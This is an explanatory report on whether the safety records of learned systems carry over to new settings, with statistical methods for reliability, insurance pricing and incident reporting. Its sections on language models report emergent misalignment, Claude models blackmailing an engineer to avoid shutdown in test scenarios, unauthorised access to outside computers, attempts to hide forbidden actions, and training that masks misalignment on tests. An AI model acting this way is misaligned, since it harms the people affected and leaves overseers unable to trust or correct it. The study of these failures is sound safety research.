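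More training did not resolve this ambiguity. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a later run of the experiment with 100,000 different levels and 200 million time steps, but none of the levels contained evidence about which of the two goals the agent had learned. When tested for pursuit of the coin, the agent finished only 3.63% above a baseline, and the researchers thought it plausible that even that small gain came from avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

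This kind of failure is harder to detect in an operating record than clumsiness. A robot that can't find its way in the port city will stop or turn in circles, and someone will probably notice. If it drives smoothly to the wrong place, the log may look normal.

Later work found two fixes for the problem in CoinRun. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level then collected coins wherever they were. In the 2023 work, an agent that kept learning in the new levels, without receiving any reward there, also pursued the coin. The first fix requires someone to suspect in advance that the coin's position matters, and the second requires the agent to spend time in the new setting before anyone relies on it.

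### Emergent misalignment in language models

Developers train language models to be helpful and to avoid causing harm, which they call alignment. Companies often fine-tune an aligned model with a good record for a job of their own. This can change its behaviour in areas unrelated to the job.

Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples in which an assistant supplies code with security holes. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. They discovered it by accident, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026). Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues report in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) that the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) puts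 the share of such answers at about 20% for GPT-4o and about 50% for the later GPT-4.1.

Betley and colleagues also ran two controls, described in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code presented as teaching material. Insecure code alone therefore can't explain the effect, because the model's general behaviour stayed largely intact when the context made such code legitimate.

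The effect also occurs with training data other than code and in models from companies other than OpenAI. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Researchers have also produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice and by rewarding them for cheating on harmless tasks.

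In emergent misalignment, as in the case of the coin, the training data fit more than one behavior. A model fine-tuned on insecure code could learn to write insecure code when asked for code, or to give harmful help with everything. Training often produces the second behavior. One explanation, which *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) attributes to Soligo and colleagues, is that the training process finds the broad solution more easily than the narrow one. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to reach a narrower solution by changing the learning schedule, but found no strong case of a model that learned its narrow task equally well and behaved better in general. Their result suggests that the outcome may be predictable from the data and the original model, unlike in the BERT experiment, where the seed alone made a large difference.

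Researchers still disagree about the cause. Some think the original model already contains something like a villainous character, learned from human writing, and that fine-tuning strengthens it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) provides the best direct evidence for this. It identifies a small set of patterns in the internal activity of one model, Qwen2.5-14B, before any fine-tuning. Blocking these patterns during fine-tuning reduced general misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the untouched model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. Other researchers emphasise the intent that the training examples imply, or properties of the training process itself. Domingues and colleagues note that the evidence for each explanation comes from a different combination of models and data, so nobody can yet test the explanations against one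 another.

The percentages also need to be read with care, because they change with the questions, the grader and the passing score. Most studies ask a model between a handful and about fifty questions, have another model grade the answers, and report a single rate. Domingues and colleagues built a larger test with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, and left out items on the subject of each fine-tuning dataset. They applied it to eight models and thirteen datasets. For twelve of the datasets, they also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers, and the controls showed almost no misalignment. This is good evidence that the effect comes from the bad answers and not from fine-tuning itself.

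Domingues and colleagues found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment misbehaved in quite different ways. In earlier work they cite, models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on bad advice tended to give dangerous recommendations. So even an accurate rate of misalignment does not identify the hazard. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination with only one seed, so some of the differences they found could be due to chance.

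Some remedies hide the problem. *Knowingly Wrong* reports work by Dubiński and colleagues on three of them: mixing good examples into the bad data, fine-tuning again on harmless data, and inoculation prompting, which asks for the bad behaviour during training so that the model won't learn it as a default. The models then looked fine on general tests but still misbehaved on prompts that resembled the original training data. A company that used one of these remedies could collect months of clean records before a customer wrote such a prompt.

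### When good behaviour does not carry over

Alignment training has the opposite problem, because the good behaviour it teaches may not carry over to enough new situations. In 2025, Anthropic reported that AI models, including its own Claude 4 models, sometimes took harmful actions in fictional test scenarios. In one scenario, the model works as an agent in a company's email system, learns that an engineer is about to shut it down, and can blackmail the engineer to prevent the shutdown.

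Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trace most of this to a change of environment. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools, such as one for sending email. That was enough while people mainly used the models for chat, but it didn't prepare the models to work as agents.

The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 generated scenarios similar to the tests, each showing an assistant that does not misbehave. The model's average rate of misbehaviour on three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When they changed the examples so that the assistant also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples reduced it to about 1%.

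Training on scenarios similar to the tests did not reduce misalignment on separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without making it much less common. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, was trained this way and had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on these scenarios.

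Quite different examples, in which a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice and the assistant gives a thoughtful answer, worked better. The assistant has no dilemma of its own and takes no action. Training on 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of this material improved the model's test results as much as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios had, and the model also did better on the separate audit. The explanations seem to matter a great deal. The researchers had Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When they skipped this step, the rate of misbehaviour rose to 19%.

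Researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the training material was not written to resemble the tests.

These results show that alignment training can carry over to very different situations, but not how far. Kutasov and colleagues tried many sets of training examples and compared them on the same few tests, so the best set's lead may come partly from that selection. The experiments also come from one company and used older models. The researchers say they can't rule out harmful behaviour in scenarios they haven't tested.

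Seven months later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of the company's models, gave a less hopeful assessment. It says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. It also mentions unwanted behaviour outside fictional tests, including attacks by Claude and other AI systems on real people's computers and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Both assessments can be true, because some training data carry over much better than others and developers can't yet reliably tell which will.

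### Small changes to easy questions

A model can also fail without new training or any obvious change of environment. Kelly and colleagues wrote 136 simple questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They made three variants of each by changing names, clause order or picture layout while keeping the task the same. They then asked each model all 544 questions six times.

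On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. Kelly and colleagues then estimated how often a model would give sixteen correct answers in a row, four to each of the four versions of a question. The average for the same five models was 86%.

Part of this fall is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time and fails at random would get sixteen answers in a row right only 61% of the time. The real figure is higher because the models get certain questions wrong repeatedly instead of failing at random.

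The four versions in each group require the same skill, but when one of the twelve best models had trouble with a group, it usually had trouble with exactly one version and answered the other three correctly every time. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version. Models failed that version in 78 of 108 tries, and the other three versions in a combined 11 of 324. A tester who had used only those three would have recorded a 97% success rate and had no reason to expect trouble with the fourth.

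Testers can't rely on their own sense of difficulty to find the questions that models get wrong. Across 19 categories, the ones that people found easier tended to be harder for the models, with a rank correlation of −0.64. People made the most mistakes in logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models had more trouble counting objects and reading text in pictures.

These failure rates are higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of a group of mostly older models had got wrong. People make mistakes too, and individual volunteers answered 91% of the original questions correctly, which is worse than the best models. But a supervisor has some idea of when a tired person will make mistakes, and the models' mistakes are much harder to anticipate.

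### Larger and more varied training data

Larger and more varied training sets can reduce these failures, so the many engineers who would blame them on too little data are partly right. D'Amour and colleagues also tested a larger classifier first trained on some 300 million images. It got 55.5% of the pixelated photographs right, compared with ResNet-50's 19.7%, and 52% of those with unusual settings, compared with 25.9%. Its copies also disagreed with each other half as often as ResNet-50's did on the photographs with unusual settings. In CoinRun, moving the coin around during training made agents more likely to pursue it. Kutasov and colleagues found that adding tool descriptions and more varied instructions to ordinary safety conversations made a model improve faster on the agent tests, even though the tools were of no use in those conversations.

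The larger classifier was still underspecified. The accuracy of its copies had a standard deviation of 0.1 points on ordinary photographs and 1.9 points on photographs with changed contrast. D'Amour and colleagues suggest that such differences may account for more of the remaining errors as models grow.

Variety in training data helps only if it separates the right function from the wrong ones. Putting coins in many positions distinguishes "get the coin" from "get to the end", but if every coin is yellow, no number of levels will distinguish "get the coin" from "get the yellow thing". Developers have to think of such a difference beforehand or be lucky enough to have it in their data.

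More varied training data can also make bad behavior generalize more broadly. In the experiments with Qwen2.5-14B, general misalignment increased when the researchers spread a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects. A plausible reason is that bad medical advice alone is consistent with a model that is bad only at medicine, while fewer such narrow explanations fit bad advice on many subjects.

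The range of situations that the data need to cover also keeps growing. Kutasov and colleagues warn that developers are rapidly expanding the tasks they train their models to do, so safety data that used to carry over well may stop doing so. The delivery company has a smaller version of the same problem. Training data from twenty cities would probably eliminate the asphalt rule, because some of those cities will have trams that run through paving. But the robots could still learn some other wrong rule that works in all twenty.

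## How much a safe record proves and how much carries over

Even on the campus, 600,000 deliveries without an injury make a high injury rate implausible but do not prove that the risk is zero. If the robots injured someone once in 100,000 deliveries on average, we would expect about six injuries by now, and the chance of none would be about 0.25%.

To turn this into a general rule, let p be the probability of an injury per delivery, and assume that it stays constant and that deliveries are independent of one another. The chance of n deliveries without an injury is (1 − p)^n, which is very nearly e^(−np) when p is small. Statisticians usually rule out a value of p if it would make such a clean record less than 5% likely. The highest value that survives satisfies

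e^(−np) = 0.05, so np = ln 20 ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is about 3/n. For the robots, the bound is one injury in 200,000 deliveries. At that rate, a company that made ten million deliveries a year would injure 50 people a year.

The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, a record this clean would occur at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound.

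Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the American research institute RAND. The US road death rate in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a company would need 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death would raise the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, and the distance to about 435 million miles.

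Measuring the death rate takes much longer than putting an upper limit on it. To estimate it to within 20% with 95% confidence, a company needs (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Injury rates are easier to measure because injuries are more common. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million injury-free miles would be enough to show, with the same confidence, that the cars' injury rate is no higher.

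When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google had 55 self-driving cars, which had covered about 1.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) reports that Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of that project, passed 200 million miles without a human driver in February 2026. Driving 275 million miles is therefore no longer impossible. But the rule of three applies only if the same system drove all those miles in the same mix of situations, and Waymo has changed its software and added cities over that time.

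### Ultra-high reliability

Some systems have to fail far less often than cars do. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers aircraft software that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Software that just met this requirement would run for ten billion hours between failures on average. Testers would wait more than a million years to see one failure if they ran a single copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

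Testing a program can still take impractically long when engineers extrapolate, which means fixing each bug they find, recording how the failure rate falls and extending the trend. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from a program whose failure probability per input had dropped from 98% to less than 0.1% over six stages of bug removal. If the trend continued perfectly, the program would meet the aircraft requirement after 23 bugs were fixed. But the later bugs would cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take 340,000 years. For five similar programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

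Another approach is to have several teams write the same program separately and use the majority output. If the versions fail independently, the chance that most of them fail together is tiny. Butler and Finelli argue that engineers can't demonstrate this independence by experiment at such low failure rates, and that existing experiments gave reason to doubt it. The same problem applies to learned systems, since several networks trained on campus data could all have learned to keep off asphalt, and they would then all classify the tram track as a footpath.

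Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion about a wider range of evidence. They examined the limits of each kind of evidence and found that combining different kinds does not solve the problem. As they recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they started from a requirement that some safety-critical systems fail less than once in a billion hours.

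Testing adds little at this level. If an assessor starts by treating every failure rate as equally plausible, then after t hours without a failure, the probability of another s hours without one is t/(t + s). The system therefore has an even chance of repeating its record once. After 10,000 clean hours, the probability of a billion more is about 1 in 100,000. An assessor who is nearly certain that the system will last that long must have been so before the test began.

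IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its strictest safety level. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the standard also recognises that ultra-high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way.

Learned systems can easily face requirements in this range. In Dietterich's truck example, the acceptable risk of death was one in 100 million hours. To show this by the rule of three, 10,000 trucks would have to drive nonstop for about three and a half years, with no deaths and no change to the software. Ordinary testing can support less demanding claims. If a farm vehicle is allowed one failure per 1,000 miles, it needs only about 3,000 failure-free miles.

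### Failure modes that have not appeared yet

The rule of three puts an upper limit on the plausible failure rate, but the company also wants to know how likely future failures are to be of a new kind. While breaking codes in the Second World War, Alan Turing devised a simple way to estimate this, which his colleague I. J. Good published in 1953.

Suppose the engineers search the campus logs and find 40 minor failures, which they sort into 12 failure modes. Half of the failures are robots getting stuck on kerbs. Six modes appear only once, including one in which a robot mistook a reflection in a puddle for a hole. The Good-Turing estimate is that 15% (6 in 40) of future failures will belong to modes the engineers have not seen. The estimated probability of a new kind of failure on any delivery is 6 in 600,000, or 1 in 100,000.

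This works because, if all the failures come from the same process, any of the 41 is equally likely to be the newest once one more occurs. The newest failure belongs to a new mode exactly when none of the other 40 shares its mode. So the probability of a new mode is the share of the 41 failures whose mode appears only once, and the 40 existing failures give a good estimate of that share.

The company can also use the estimate to work out how much it can gain from repairs. The robots currently fail once in 15,000 deliveries. If the engineers fix all 12 known failure modes and create no new ones, the robots will still fail about once in 100,000 deliveries, each time in a way that is not in the old log.

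A system can have many of these rare failure modes. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each of which causes a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. One such bug hardly matters, but a system with a thousand of them will fail about once every five years, and almost every failure will be one that nobody has seen before.

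The Good-Turing estimate does not show what the unseen failure modes are or how much harm they could do. It also depends on how finely the engineers sort the failures, and it is rough because only six modes were seen exactly once. The most serious limitation for the delivery company is that the estimate applies only to the campus. If the 41st failure happens in the port city, it is no longer equally likely to be any card in the pile, so the reasoning behind the estimate no longer holds. A fault that would appear once in 5,000 years on the campus might appear every day on a street with trams.

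### Moving the record

An assessor usually knows more about a system than its failure count, such as how carefully engineers designed its emergency stop. In Bayesian inference, the assessor uses this knowledge to choose a prior, which gives a probability to every possible failure rate, and then updates it with the operating record to get a posterior. But when the record contains few or no failures, the posterior depends heavily on the exact shape of the prior, which nobody can fully justify.

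Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only a few beliefs. It then finds the prior that fits those beliefs and gives the least confidence in the system. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a company that tries to build cars 100 times safer than human drivers. The assessor is 90% confident that the company has succeeded, and wants to become 95% confident that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers.

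The worst prior puts 90% of the probability on cars that only just meet the company's target, and the other 10% on cars that are only just worse than human drivers. Cars of the second kind are the hardest to rule out, because a slightly bad car can easily produce a long clean record by luck. After n miles without a death, the assessor's confidence is

0.9e^(−εn) / (0.9e^(−εn) + 0.1e^(−pn)),

where p is the human death rate per mile and ε is a hundredth of it. This reaches 95% after 69 million miles, compared with 275 million under the rule of three. If the assessor had started with only 10% confidence in the company, it would take 476 million miles. The starting belief therefore makes an enormous difference. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on a simple safety subsystem that does not rely on machine learning, because engineers can verify one by conventional methods.

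To move the record from city A to city B, the assessor needs one more belief, which is how likely it is that the cars are no more dangerous in B than in A. Zhao and colleagues calculated how far the cars must drive in B after 69 million death-free miles in A:

| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Death-free miles needed in B |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

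Even a 1% doubt that B is no worse than A means driving another 19 million miles in B. With a 20% doubt, the cars need more miles in B than the 69 million that were enough for A without any earlier record. This is because the assessor had a strong belief about A, that the cars probably met the company's target there, but has only a weaker one about B, that it is probably no worse than A. An assessor who can justify the strong belief for B directly would do better to assess B from scratch, without the record from A.

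Beyond a certain point, more safe miles in A increase the number of safe miles needed in B. If the cars drive extremely far in A without a death, one explanation is that A is unusually easy. That makes the remaining doubt about B more important, and only driving in B can reduce it.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues applied the method in August 2026 to a much smaller change, from winter to summer in the same city with the same vehicle. Their assessor is 80% confident, for each season, that the vehicle fails in at most 1 in 10,000 scenarios, and 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter. They want to support the claim that the vehicle fails in at most 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios.

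In one example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones, so the old evidence keeps roughly an eighth of its value. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios and no winter record, the assessor's confidence is 0.844. Adding 1,000 winter scenarios raises it to about 0.899. By then the gain is levelling off, because more winter driving can remove doubts about winter but can't rule out the 10% chance the assessor gives to summer being worse.

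The 90% belief is reasonable for a change of season. Weather and traffic data can show that difficult conditions, such as rain and darkness, become less common, and in the example they fall from 14% of scenarios to 9%. But the delivery company doesn't know whether the port city is worse for its robots, and nobody can be 90% confident that it isn't without knowing what the robots do in front of a tram.

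Counting difficult scenarios also won't show how well a safe record carries over, because engineers decide which scenarios count as difficult. If the robots have learned to keep off asphalt, a sunny, quiet square where tram rails cross pale paving is one of the most dangerous places in the city, but an engineer would probably class it as easy.

Conservative Bayesian inference at least requires a company to write down how confident it is that the new environment is no more hazardous than the old one, so a regulator can ask where the number came from. A company that simply reuses its old record is acting as if it were 100% certain of this, usually without saying so.

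### When the record does not say what kind of failure occurred

The word "conservative" can also be falsely reassuring. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (August 2026), Kizito Salako and Rabiu Muhammad consider a self-driving car's monitor, which either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. It can fail by intervening when there is no danger or by missing a real danger. Some logs record the type of failure, while others record only that the monitor failed.

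The two kinds of log give the same result until the monitor first fails. Suppose the monitor has made about 900 billion correct decisions, its assessor is 95% confident in it, and then it fails once. Under the worst-case calculation, the assessor needs about 10 billion more correct decisions to regain that confidence if the log doesn't give the type of failure, and about 10 trillion if it does.

An assessor who doesn't know which type of failure occurred ends up more confident than one who does, which seems backwards. This happens because a good monitor might almost never make one of the two mistakes, so that mistake is strong evidence that a monitor is not good. An assessor who doesn't know the type can't draw this conclusion, and the calculation treats the failure as ordinary bad luck. In one version, the assessor's prior beliefs allow that a good monitor has practically no chance of one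 type of failure. A single failure of known type then destroys the assessor's confidence, and no number of later successes will restore it.

To handle an incomplete log, Salako and Muhammad propose that the assessor run the calculation for every combination of failure types consistent with the log and use the lowest resulting confidence. For two failures of unknown type, there are three combinations to check.

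Salako and Muhammad also question the assumption that failures are independent. Driving conditions tend to persist, so even an unreliable system can go a long time without failing while conditions are easy. The delivery robots, for example, might make 50,000 deliveries on an almost empty campus during the summer holidays. When Salako and Muhammad allow for some doubt about independence, a growing failure-free record at first raises the assessor's confidence but eventually lowers it, because a very long record starts to look more like the result of easy conditions than of a reliable system.

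### How an insurer would price a new city

Insurers can't wait for certainty. When a robotaxi company enters a new city, someone has to set a premium before there is any local record. Actuaries, the mathematicians who do this, have dealt with thin records for more than a century, and their usual tool is a weighted average:

estimate = Z × the city's own rate + (1 − Z) × the average over all cities.

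The credibility weight Z is w/(w + K), where w is the city's exposure in miles and K is the random variation within a city divided by the real variation between cities. If a city's figures vary a lot from month to month, K is large and the city's own record counts for less. Large real differences between cities make K small, so the city's own record counts for more, because the average over other cities is a poor guide to any one of them.

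Jang applied this in June 2026 to 648 crashes that Waymo reported to the US road-safety regulator for June 2025 to April 2026.

| City | Crashes | Million miles | Crashes per million miles | Weight Z | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

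These weights correspond to a K of about 56 million miles, the distance Waymo would have to drive in a city before that city's record counted as much as the average. Even Phoenix hasn't reached that point. A new city's record has a weight of zero, so the formula predicts the overall average of 5.59 crashes per million miles. That prediction would have been almost twice Phoenix's recorded rate and little more than half of Austin's.

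Crash rates vary widely between cities, even though one company operates all the cars and about 99% of the crashes involve the same labelled software version. Austin's rate is three and a half times that of Phoenix. With 74 and 134 crashes, chance alone can't explain the gap.

Part of the difference between cities may come from the mileage figures. The regulator's file contains crashes but not miles, so Jang estimated the miles from totals that Waymo had published. The estimated total is 116 million, but it could plausibly be anywhere from 100 to 130 million. Jang divided this total among the cities by their shares of all the miles Waymo had driven up to December 2025. Austin is the newest of the four services, so its share of recent driving was probably larger than its share of the historical total. If so, its true crash rate is lower than 10.15, and the rate in Phoenix, the oldest service,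 is probably higher than 2.90.

Jang also tried to improve on a plain average by giving the most weight to cities that resemble the new one. A small neural network compared seven cities by their road layout, population, land use and past crashes. On a similarity scale that goes up to 1, it scored Boston and San Francisco at 0.87 and Austin and Phoenix at 0.91. But Austin and Phoenix have the highest and lowest crash rates of the four. Unless the mileage figures are badly wrong, the features the network compared leave out whatever makes Waymo's crash rates in those two cities so different.

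Jang tested the approach by predicting each city's crashes from the other three cities' data. Each model's score is the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual number of crashes, so a score nearer to zero is better. A model with the same crash rate for every city scored −133 in total, while the four models with rates that could differ by city scored between −28 and −30. Of those four, the one that did not use similarity between cities scored slightly better than the three that did, but Jang notes that the order changes from one run to the next.

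It is clearly a mistake to assume that a new city will have the same crash rate as the old ones. The better models mostly avoid it by predicting less precisely. Their scores of about −6 for Phoenix mean that they gave its actual crash count a probability of roughly 1 in 400, which is typical of a prediction spread over several hundred possible counts. Jang's simulations suggest that even if the learned measure of similarity is better than a simpler one, it would take about twelve cities to detect the difference.

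For three cities outside the data, Jang's model makes these predictions in crashes per million miles:

| City | Median | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Denver | 0.98 | 0.20 to 3.94 |
| Boston | 1.18 | 0.14 to 8.28 |
| Miami | 0.68 | 0.045 to 11.35 |

The upper end of the Miami interval is about 250 times the lower end. An insurer could hardly set a premium from a range that wide, but the width probably accurately reflects how little one can infer about a fifth city from data on four.

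The medians are stranger, because all three are far below 2.90, the lowest rate in any of the four real cities, and nothing in the data suggests that the new cities would be so much safer. The likely explanation is that the formula for new cities leaves out the effect of the software version. For the four known cities, the model adds this effect to several others on a logarithmic scale. For the version involved in nearly all the crashes, the effect is +1.81, which multiplies the crash rate by e^1.81, or about 6. Multiplying the medians by 6 gives roughly 4 for Miami, 6 for Denver and 7 for Boston, all within the range of the real cities.

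Waymo does not publish how many miles each software version drove, so the main version's sixfold effect may largely reflect how widely the company used it rather than how dangerous it is. Even so, an insurer who relied on the published medians would expect far too few crashes.

These figures don't measure how often Waymo caused crashes, because the regulator's file includes every reportable crash regardless of fault, even if another driver hit a stationary robotaxi. In an earlier study that Jang cites, insurance claims for which Waymo was liable were about a tenth as frequent. The model also leaves out crash severity, so it counts a scraped bumper and a death the same.

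### Software updates

An update changes the system that the old record describes, even if the robots never leave the campus. In the model of Zhao and colleagues, an update has the same effect as a move to another city. If we read "city B" in their table as "version B", an assessor who is 99% confident that an update did no harm still needs 19 million death-free miles with the new version.

Failures make this worse, because they are the main reason for updating. If a test car killed someone, its developers would have to redesign it. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) note in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that the redesign could make the earlier data on deaths obsolete. The company would then have no record for the redesigned car.

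Many companies point instead to disengagements, the times during road tests when a human driver takes over because the software is in difficulty. These have generally become rarer over the years. Zhao and colleagues consider this trend useful for planning tests but not for deciding whether a car is safe. One reason is that drivers come to trust the software as it improves and pay less attention, so they may miss dangerous moments when they should have taken over.

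The trend also shows the average effect of updates, while safety today depends on the latest one. If nine updates improved the software and the tenth made it much worse, a forecast based on the first nine would look accurate until the next failure came earlier than predicted.

Developers can look for such a setback before release by running the new version in a simulator and on cases that caused trouble before. Passing these tests is good evidence that the known problems have not returned, but weaker evidence about everything else, because retraining can change a network's behaviour in situations nobody tested. Two versions of the robots' software could pass the same campus tests and still behave differently at a tram crossing, much as the image classifiers that D'Amour and colleagues retrained differed on damaged photographs.

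A part's safety record may not carry over even when the part stays the same. Zhao and colleagues point out that how often a safety subsystem succeeds depends on which failures of the learned part it has to handle, and these change whenever the learned part does. Suppose the robots have a simple bumper switch that cuts the motor on contact. The company never changes it, and it has worked every time in three years. But under the old software, the robots only ever bumped kerbs at walking pace. If the new software drives faster and misjudges parked vans, the same switch has to handle harder impacts in less time.

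## What incident records leave out

The calculations above all start from a count of failures, which is usually too low. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the route from a harmful event to a public database as a funnel with six filters: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture by a database, and fit with the database's scope.

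### One accident and six filters

Suppose one of the delivery robots rolls off a lowered kerb in the port city on a wet evening. A cyclist swerves to avoid it, falls and breaks her wrist. The robot never touched her, so its bumper switch didn't close and the log shows a normal delivery. Unless she complains, the company won't learn of the accident. At the hospital she says she slipped on the cobbles, and the doctor records a bicycle accident, because neither of them thinks of the robot's software as the cause.

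If a cyclist who fell near a robot writes to the company six weeks later, it may already have deleted the video. If it still has the video, it may pay her and tell nobody. The local paper may print four lines about the accident, but the people who supply the databases may not read it. An editor who does see the story still has to decide whether her fall counts as harm from an AI system.

Incidents can go unnoticed even when the evidence is on file. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the test environment to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 old transcripts. The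 search missed the fourth, which dated from January 2026 and went unnoticed in the company's files until August, when staff were collecting transcripts for METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

Companies do not disclose many of the events they notice. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) found in *Whose Risks Count?* that the companies that provide or run AI systems report fewer than 2% of incidents themselves. The think tank CNAS (2026) quotes an OpenAI employee who told *TIME* that incidents related to a publicised one had been happening internally "for a while".

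Whether an incident gets recorded depends on who happens to read about it. The AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection built mostly from news reports, had received 5,866 submissions when Mengesha and colleagues examined it, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit articles as they come across them. The other large database, run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, collects news automatically and sorts it with language models. The summary of one entry, OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026), mentions cybersecurity breaches, but the software labelled it a "hazard" rather than an incident, on the grounds that the article described no harm that had already happened.

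Even modest losses at each filter add up to a large loss. Suppose 70% of the events that reach each of the six filters get through it. Of 1,000 harmful events, people detect 700 and attribute 490 of those to the system, and only 118 reach the database. If the rate were 90% at each filter, 531 would reach it, and at 40%, only 4 would. So if a dramatic kind of harm passes each filter at 90% and an equally common slow kind passes at 40%, the database will contain about 130 entries on the first for every entry on the second.

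According to Mengesha and colleagues, incident records are most likely to capture harms that are sudden, dramatic, obviously connected with AI, and suffered by English-speaking people with the means to make themselves heard. A typical example is a fatal self-driving car crash that a regulator investigates. Slow and diffuse harms tend to go unrecorded. A bank in a country where few people speak English might use a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes for years, then replace it before anyone has described the pattern.

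Some harms can't be tied to a particular date. If old people in the port city gradually stop walking to the market because robots crowd the pavement, no single day's events would be recorded as an incident. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, note that the databases they used define an incident as a single event, so harms that build up over time are unlikely to appear.

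### Reporting, use and harm per use

For one kind of harm, the number of entries in a database is roughly

N = E × h × r,

where E is exposure, h is the harm per use, and r is the share of harmful events that get through all six filters. Suppose that in one year the use of a system triples, the harm per use halves, and newspapers become three times as likely to report each case. The number of entries goes up 4.5 times, although each use is now half as dangerous. A count can also fall while a system gets more dangerous, if journalists lose interest.

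Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate these quantities for chatbots and self-harm. They asked in how many conversations a chatbot encourages self-harm, or fails to discourage it, when someone in the US seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The AIID had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025.

Only six of the twelve concerned individual people. Three described safety tests, and three were broader stories, such as a warning from the American Psychological Association. The OECD's database returned 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but it contains many duplicates, partly because it can treat articles about the same event as separate events if they were published more than four days apart. Removing duplicates and broader stories left one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025.

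To estimate exposure, they used OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of its users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied this share to their estimates of all weekly US chatbot users, which were 34 million in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They used OpenAI's tests of its models to estimate that 60% of replies in such conversations were harmful until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year.

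| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching AIID entries | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Of these, conversations with harmful replies | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
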